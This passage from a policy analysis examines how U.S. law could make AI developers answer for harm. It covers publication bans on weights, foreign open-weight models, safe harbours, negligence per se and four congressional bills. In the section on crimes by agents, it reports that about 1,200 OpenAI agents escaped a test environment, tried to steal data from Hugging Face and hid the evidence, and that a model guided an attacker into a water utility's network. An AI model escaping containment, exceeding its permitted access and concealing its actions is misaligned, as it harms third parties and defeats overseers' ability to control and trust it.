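American courts are much more hostile to rules that stop publication than to awards of damages afterwards. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the human-readable source code of an encryption program. The government classed it as a weapon and told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for him, two to one. It held that source code could be speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. It also held that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadlines and lacked proper court review.

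The ruling is a weak precedent. The court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The judges also limited their reasoning to source code. Nobody can read billions of numerical weights as an explanation of anything, so weights look more like the machine-readable version of a program, which the ruling did not cover. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

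Developers could answer that researchers study and compare published weights, so a ban would keep scientific information from them. Courts have not settled the question for AI models.

A court's ruling could depend on how the law is designed. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films. It held that a censor must go to court quickly, must prove that the film is unprotected, and may hold the film back only briefly before a judge decides. If those rules applied to weights, Anthropic's draft would probably do well, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge first. FRONTIER's July version set time limits and made the government justify its orders. A licence that kept weights private until the developer proved them safe would be at much greater risk of being struck down. Courts are therefore most likely to uphold designs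 that allow a model's release when the evidence is unclear.

### Time lost by defenders

Delaying a model's release also delays access for people who would use it to protect themselves. Suppose a hosted model can find flaws in an electricity company's software, and attackers will be able to download an equally capable model four months later. The company has four months to repair its systems if it gets the hosted model immediately, but only one if a licence takes three months. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, customers who used them for defence lost access along with everyone else.

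A licensing law could let trusted defenders use the model while the tests continue, as Anthropic did voluntarily with an earlier release. Choosing these defenders is difficult. A regulator can quickly approve a few large utilities, but the small ones with the weakest security may be the last to get access.

### Developers in other countries

Liability and licensing both work only if American courts or officials can reach the developer. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights. Chinese developers had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla. OpenRouter's figures do not count people who run a model on their own machines, as the blackout attackers did.

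A victim who sued a Chinese developer in an American court would first have to show that the court had jurisdiction over it. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker was injured by a British company's metal-cutting machine. The US Supreme Court held that he could not sue in New Jersey because the company had not aimed its business at that state. A developer that only posted a file online for anyone in the world to download could make the same argument. Even if the victim won, a Chinese court might not enforce the judgment. Chinese courts have recognised a few American judgments since 2017, but their guidance lets them refuse damages far above the actual loss, which would undermine the punitive damages Weil proposes.

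American courts have more power over a company that wants American customers. Homeowners in the United States blamed plasterboard from Taishan Gypsum, a Chinese manufacturer, for corroding their pipes and wiring. Taishan ignored a 2010 judgment, so in 2014 a federal judge barred it from doing business in the country until it took part in the case. Taishan later paid the judgment, and in 2019 it agreed to settle most of the remaining claims for $248 million. Such a ban would have little effect on a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in America.

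Licensing has the same problem. U.S. regulators can refuse to approve a Chinese model, but they can't stop its developer from publishing the weights in China. They would have to act against companies within U.S. jurisdiction instead.

Congress could require American websites to remove unapproved weights and keep records of who downloads the rest. The law would probably have to state this duty explicitly, because an existing federal statute protects websites from many claims over what other people post. The rule would be easy to enforce against these websites because they have assets and known addresses. But people could still get copies from foreign websites or file-sharing networks, and criminals would do so while American researchers and utilities mostly obeyed the ban.

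A company that sells access to a Chinese model in the United States is a better target. The law could treat it as an importer and give it the developer's duties to test the model, monitor users and pay for harm. In many states, buyers of ordinary goods can already sue the seller when courts can't reach the manufacturer. Treating the company as an importer would help against attackers who used its hosted service, but not against those who downloaded the weights.

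Lawmakers could also make foreign developers appoint a registered agent, a representative in the country who accepts lawsuits and official orders. Members of Congress have proposed this for foreign manufacturers since 2009 without success. The EU's AI Act already requires many foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, and exempts open-source models only if they don't pose what the act calls systemic risk. An agent saves victims months of delay in starting a suit, but it doesn't provide money to pay a judgment. The law would also need to require a bond or local insurance, and a developer with no American income might stay out of the US market.

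Export controls apply to things leaving the United States. They can restrict an American developer's hosted model, as happened to Anthropic, and might stop it from sending unpublished weights abroad. But American export rules generally exempt software that is already public, and they can't keep out weights that a foreign developer has put online. The Commerce Department has a separate power over foreign technology, which it used in 2024 to ban the sale of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, but free files are much harder to block than a commercial product.

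Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain. Advanced chips are one such point, because a developer needs thousands of them to train a frontier model, and customs officers can stop a chip shipment more easily than a download. Restricting chips can slow Chinese developers, but it does not distinguish between safe and dangerous models.

Foreign releases also limit what an American licence can achieve. In the earlier example, publishing weights instead of hosting the model with safeguards raised expected harm by $80 million a year. If nobody else published a similar model, delaying publication by a year would prevent all of that harm. Mozilla cites estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a Chinese developer published an equally capable model after four months and attackers switched to it, the delay would prevent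 only about $27 million of harm. China's government could order its developers to wait too, and Cantwell's framework calls for common international standards, but making the delay last the full year would require an agreement with Beijing.

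## Laws that combine liability with rules

A legislature can require safeguards before release and still let victims sue afterwards, as American law does for cars, drugs and aircraft. It then has to decide how much complying with the rules should protect a developer in court. If compliance is a complete defense, the threat of lawsuits gives developers no reason to do more than the rules require, but if courts ignore compliance, developers still have to guess what a jury will consider careful.

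### What obeying a rule is worth in court

Suppose a law requires the $30 million safeguards from the earlier examples, which leave $20 million a year of expected harm. For another $5 million a year, the developer could have staff review suspicious accounts, which would prevent $15 million of that harm. The table assumes that the developer can pay damages in full and that victims can prove every part of their claim except carelessness.

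| Effect of having obeyed the rule | Expected damages without the review | Review plus expected damages | Buys the review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | Nothing | $5 million | No |
| Evidence of care, with one chance in ten that a court would still expect the review | $2 million | $5 million | No |
| Evidence of care, with one chance in two | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |
| No effect, because liability is strict | $20 million | $10 million | Yes |

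With a complete defence, the developer would refuse the review even if it cost only $50,000, because its expected damages are already zero. The regulator could require the review, but it would first have to learn of it, most likely from a developer. A developer with this defence has a reason to keep quiet about a good new safeguard, because a regulator that hears of it may require it.

If complying with the rules is only evidence of reasonable care, the developer pays for account review when it thinks the chance that a court would expect the review is greater than one in four. Victims' lawyers can raise that chance by showing that competitors already review accounts.

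Without a rule, a developer facing liability has to guess which precautions a court will expect, and it can take too many or too few. Suppose a $15 million audit would cut the remaining harm from $20 million to $8 million. The audit costs $3 million more than it saves. But if the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a jury would call skipping the audit careless, skipping it means $16 million in expected damages, so the developer buys it. The same developer may skip the account review because it thinks juries will never ask about it. Richard Craswell and John Calfee analysed this effect in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). A published rule removes some of the guesswork, which helps most if the regulator has chosen the right precautions.

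In American law, federal approval blocks lawsuits over some medical products but not others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery, and the Supreme Court held that federal approval of the device barred his claims under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court upheld an award to a musician who had lost her arm after a drug injection, although the FDA had approved the drug's label. The statute on devices expressly overrides conflicting state requirements, while the statute on drugs does not. A licensing law for AI could follow either model, so its effect on lawsuits would depend on what it says about state law rather than on its testing requirements.

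### When breaking a rule proves carelessness

Breaking a safety rule makes a defendant easier to hold liable. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, violating a safety statute without an excuse is itself a failure to take reasonable care, so the jury doesn't have to decide what a careful person would have done. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man driving a buggy at night without legally required lights died in a collision with a car. New York's highest court held that driving without the lights was negligence in itself, not just evidence of it. California instead presumes negligence and lets the defendant rebut the presumption. The EU's new product liability directive has a similar presumption for products that don't meet mandatory safety requirements.

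Treating a violation as automatic proof of carelessness makes a rule a much stronger deterrent than its fines alone. Under an ordinary negligence rule, the developer with $60 billion and an even chance of a judgment expects to pay $30 million a year if it skips the $30 million safeguards, so it saves nothing by skipping them or by buying them. If automatic proof raised the chance of a judgment to three in four, it would expect to pay $45 million and would buy the safeguards. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53, by comparison, is $1 million.

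The doctrine covers only the kind of accident that the rule was meant to prevent. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner broke a law requiring pens for animals on deck, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. The plaintiff lost because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading. Similarly, a developer's failure to file a report on time might do little to help a blackout victim's case. The victim must also prove causation.

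SB 53 creates a further difficulty because it lets developers write their own safety plans and then requires them to follow those plans. If a developer promised to test its model with the refusals removed and didn't, a victim could argue that the broken promise proves negligence. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the developer to promise less, so negligence per se works better when someone else writes the standards.

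### Certification in exchange for protection

Dean Ball's proposal for private governance would offer developers protection from lawsuits if they accepted stricter standards. A government commission would license private bodies to publish safety standards and to audit, about once a year, the developers that chose to join them. A certified developer would have a safe harbour, meaning that nobody could sue it in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its private regulator withdrew the certificate.

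Ball argues that the law already treats other basic technologies this way. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and nobody sues a power company because a criminal used electricity. He thinks the case against liability is even stronger for AI because courts ask whether a harm was foreseeable, and almost any human act is a foreseeable use of intelligence. He compares the developer to someone in a world of apes who discovers and sells spring water that gives drinkers human intelligence. Ball doesn't think the seller should be liable for everything anyone does with intelligence from then on.

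The comparison with utilities has the same weakness that Anthropic saw in the comparison with laptops. Unlike a power company, an AI developer can train its product to refuse harmful requests. The argument about foreseeability also matters less if a law covers only a few kinds of catastrophe, as SB 1047 did.

Ball's practical objections to lawsuits are harder to answer. About half of what defendants pay in tort cases goes to lawyers and other costs, whereas about 85 per cent of the money in the federal vaccine programme reaches victims. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese agent that ran on models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If a business used Manus to do harm, an American victim would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, even if it had played only a small part.

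The scheme would let several private regulators compete, which could tempt developers to choose the most lenient. To counter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. If one company's badly supervised model caused a disaster, its competitors under the same regulator would suffer too. The threat would be weaker if revocation removed protection only for later harms, because the company responsible could still escape paying for the disaster that prompted it.

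Developers have a financial reason to join a voluntary safe harbour only if it saves them more in lawsuits than it costs them to comply. A developer that expects to pay $2 million a year in damages will not join a scheme that makes it spend $5 million on account reviews. Ball's proposal therefore depends on a credible threat of liability for developers that stay outside. That threat may be weakest for developers that publish weights, because victims have so much trouble tracing their models. Ball suggests that open models could have private regulators of their own.

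He also offers weaker versions, including one in which the safe harbour would cover only harms below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above the threshold, courts would either give a certified developer no protection or presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This is easier to defend politically than full immunity for a catastrophe. But it would remove liability for harms that most large developers could pay for, which the threat of damages deters best, and keep it for harms that might bankrupt them. It would also remove the smaller cases in which Weil wants courts to award punitive damages.

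The presumption of care would give developers little extra protection in an ordinary negligence case, because the victim already has to prove that the developer was careless. It would protect them much more only if the law required unusually strong proof to overcome it, or applied it to claims that don't depend on carelessness.

Congress has already made a trade of this kind for products that defend against terrorists. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, the Department of Homeland Security can approve an anti-terrorism product and limit the seller's liability after an attack to the amount of insurance that the department requires. Victims can't get punitive damages. If the product passes a further review, the seller also gets a defence that victims can overcome only by showing that the seller deceived the department. The government feared that lawsuits would stop companies from selling these products.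 The same reasoning applies to an AI model that helps utilities find flaws in their software, but that model may also help attackers.

### The case for lawsuits instead of new rules

By September 2026, the Trump administration was arguing for liability in place of new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, who had left his job as White House AI adviser in March but still chaired the president's council on science and technology, agreed. Both thought existing law was enough.

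They also accused the leading labs of trying to escape responsibility. Bessent imagined the labs warning of a 10 per cent chance of extinction and then asking the government to take over their liability. He said the administration would refuse, and that the labs "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for an antitrust exemption and for an approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

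This position is strong because it doesn't depend on officials knowing which safeguards work. If the labs believe their own warnings, the prospect of paying for a disaster should already make them careful. But Bessent and Sacks relied on existing law, under which a developer may owe strangers no duty, victims may be unable to prove causation, and the largest harms would cost more than any company could pay.

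On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed an incident during testing, the White House's new AI task force said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, which lawsuits don't ensure. Eastland notes that the task force didn't say what would happen to companies that disobeyed. Nine days earlier, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had told senators that the law did not require AI companies to report when someone hacked or exploited their most advanced models. California and New York require reports of some serious incidents. Reporting rules also help liability work, because a victim can't sue a developer over an attack without knowing that a model was involved.

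### What the labs had asked for

In an essay that September called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow down. He also suggested that the US government help coordinate safety standards worldwide and make them legally binding. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar argument. These were the labs' best-known requests that month, and they did not include immunity from lawsuits. An antitrust exemption would let competitors agree on a slower pace without prosecutors treating them as a cartel, but a blackout victim could still sue any of them.

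An approval process could supersede product liability, as Sacks feared, if Congress copied the law on medical devices. If it copied the law on drugs, developers would need approval and would still face lawsuits. Anthropic's October draft bill, as Tech Times UK describes it, mainly limits when the government could act against a model, which is a separate question from when a victim could sue the model's developer.

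In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House a voluntary federal partnership whose members would receive liability protections, including relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. In April 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would protect developers from liability for critical harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. A developer would qualify only if it published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill.

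SB 3444 required much less of developers in return for protection than Ball would. A developer could admit in a published report that it had skipped the $30 million safeguards, and victims would then have to prove that skipping them was reckless, not just careless. Illinois legislators instead sent the governor SB 315 that year, a frontier AI bill that requires outside audits.

Bessent's complaint therefore fits OpenAI's record better than Anthropic's. In 2024, Anthropic asked California to make developers share liability when weaknesses in their safety plans contributed to a catastrophe.

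### Why liability is no argument against regulation

Gary Marcus agrees with Sacks that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause. But in Marcus (2026), *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, he objects to supporters of liability treating it as a reason to reject regulation. He points out that aviation has and needs both. Karen Kornbluh, a former official in charge of national AI policy, described how the two work together for cars, planes, drugs and financial services, where the government sets standards, checks compliance and investigates incidents, and companies are liable for breaking the rules and for causing harm.

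Aviation also shows that liability and rules can coexist without compliance being a complete defence. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court held that federal certification of an aircraft engine did not by itself protect its maker from a claim that the design was defective.

Marcus had argued the point with Senator Josh Hawley at a hearing in 2023. Hawley distrusted agencies because the industries they regulate tend to capture them, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Altman answered that people probably could sue already, and agreed that clearer laws would be good. Marcus said that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful even before a court rules.

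Hawley was right that the threat of liability can deter developers before any verdict, but gaps in the law weaken that threat. The investor Mark Cuban raised a related problem with Sacks's position: somebody has to pass new liability laws for AI or work out how the old ones apply. Hawley has since sponsored bills for both liability and regulation. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes this stance as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

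### Crimes by people and crimes by agents

Some doubts about existing law concern AI agents that do harm without a human criminal. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes one such case and one with a human attacker, both of which senators heard about at a hearing on 30 September 2026. In the first, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data from the AI company Hugging Face and hid the evidence. In the second, a model guided the attacker into the control network of a water utility and tried more than 2,800 attacks on its passwords.

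The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intent. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI intended the attack on Hugging Face, so prosecutors might have no one to charge. Ohm raised this problem at the hearing. Stanciuc reports that Weil thinks existing law may hold nobody liable when an AI agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

The person who attacked the water utility and the group in the blackout case presumably intended their crimes. Prosecutors can charge such people under the hacking law, and victims can sue them. It is unclear whether victims can also recover damages from the developer. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, told Bloomberg that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model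 to do.

The federal hacking law gives victims little help against developers, because it lets people sue over hacking that damages their computers but expressly excludes claims for negligent software design. Unless Congress changes that law, victims have to rely on state tort law, where duty and causation are uncertain.

### Four bills in Congress

Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 differ greatly in what they would make a developer answer for. Congress has passed none of them.

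| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senators Durbin and Hawley | Senators Hawley and Murphy | Representative Trahan | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan |
| When a developer is liable | Negligent design or warnings, a broken express warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | It lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack | Even if it took reasonable care | Penalties for breaking disclosure and audit rules; no new damages claim |
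| Who may act | Federal and state attorneys general, individuals and groups of victims | Federal and state attorneys general; civil as well as criminal liability | Injured third parties | Federal and state attorneys general |
| Misuse by other people | Only if the developer's own fault or a defect contributed | Hacking only | Main concern is harm by agents | Safety plans and audits must cover it |
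| State law | Survives unless it conflicts; states may go further | No override reported | No override reported | Blocks rules on model development for three years, but keeps ordinary tort claims |
| Latest known status | Introduced in September 2025 | Introduced by 1 October 2026 | Draft, 7 October 2026 | Discussion draft, 4 June 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act would turn familiar product liability rules into a federal statute. Its four grounds of liability mix negligence with strict liability (Bexis, 2025). *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, explains that the Act would classify AI systems as products, which would settle the dispute over whether software is a product. The Act prescribes no particular safety steps, as the Senate Judiciary Committee stresses, so developers would have to guess what a court expects.

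The AI LEAD Act fits catastrophic misuse awkwardly. The attackers' model worked as they wanted, so the blackout victims would still have to show that its design was careless or defective. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, refers to harm to a "business or consumer", and the man with the breathing machine was not a consumer of the model. The bill also defines a deployer more broadly than usual, including people who use a system for their own purposes. Someone who deliberately misused a system could therefore be liable as if they were its developer. That would give victims another claim against the attackers, but the attackers still couldn't pay.

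The act would do more about foreign developers. They would have to appoint a registered agent before offering an AI system in the United States. If a developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, a deployer would have to pay in its place and could then try to recover the money. A company that sold access to a Chinese model would therefore have a strong reason to check the model's safeguards first. The act would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026) criticises such terms in the case for its ARCH Act because small companies often can't test or fix the models they buy.

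The Hawley–Murphy bill is narrower and harsher. It would amend the hacking law, so it would cover the blackout if an AI agent did the hacking, but not an attack with a virus. 葉 reports that an agent's operator would be liable if it knew the agent would recklessly cause damage, while the developer would be liable if it was merely careless about safeguards against a hacking ability it should have known about. Murphy said executives could go to prison, which would matter to managers of a company with too little money for damages to deter it. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill was introduced on 1 October.

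Hawley presented the bill mainly as an answer to agents that attack on their own. But the developer's duty depends on the agent's abilities and safeguards, which suggests that the duty would also apply when a criminal directs the agent. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes the senators' aim as liability for misuse as well as for rogue agents. If a developer published weights, a court might not consider its safeguards reasonable under this bill if anyone could remove them for a few dollars.

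Trahan's CLAIM Act draft would go furthest in changing the standard of fault. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents. Victims would still have to prove causation, but not carelessness, which the Future of Life Institute calls an impossible burden when the evidence is inside the developer's offices. If the final text covered only agents acting on their own, it would not help the blackout victims, because the attackers chose the target. If it also covered agents that follow a criminal's instructions, it would raise the same questions about open weights as other strict liability rules.

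Trahan's earlier draft with Jay Obernolte, the Great American AI Act, relies on rules. Large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. The auditors would examine the developers twice a year and would have to refer violations to the attorneys general if a catastrophic risk was imminent, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The risks include hacking and help with biological weapons, so the audits would cover misuse by people.

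The draft contains no safe harbour. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it would preserve remedies "available under the common law, including product liability claims". Audit results would therefore be useful evidence in court, for the developer if they were good and for its victims if they were bad. Of the four proposals, this one comes closest to the combination that Marcus wants, because developers would have to meet the federal rules and liability would still give them a reason to do more.

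### Whether state law survives

The Great American AI Act would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper thinks this could include the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office says the draft would turn the main requirements of those laws into national standards. State laws about deployment and what happens afterwards would survive, as would laws that apply to everyone, so the Act should not block an ordinary negligence suit over careless testing. A state version of the ARCH Act would be open to challenge because it singles out frontier developers, but its supporters could argue that it concerns harm after release.

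The override and the federal rules on disclosure and audits would both last three years. If Congress failed to renew them, states could regulate development again. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and that the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours. Trahan later wrote the FRONTIER Act.

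Stan reports that the Senate negotiators' draft on blocking unsafe releases would override state AI laws. The Trump America AI Act, a federal discussion draft from March 2026, would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override some state rules but allow stronger state protections, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

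Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, has argued for a federal moratorium that would also stop states from writing their own liability rules for AI. He worries that 50 different sets of rules would hurt small developers, and that state judges lack the expertise to apply them consistently. According to a reply published by the Institute for Law & AI, he underestimates both the limits of federal regulation and the advantages of liability.

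Conflicting state rules about how to train a model would be a significant burden, since a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. Differences in liability for damages are easier to manage because a developer can meet the strictest state's standard of care everywhere. But that gives the strictest state considerable influence over releases in the other 49, including releases that would mostly benefit people in those states. If Congress overrode state liability without replacing it with a federal claim, blackout victims could lose their best route to damages before any court had decided whether they could recover that way.
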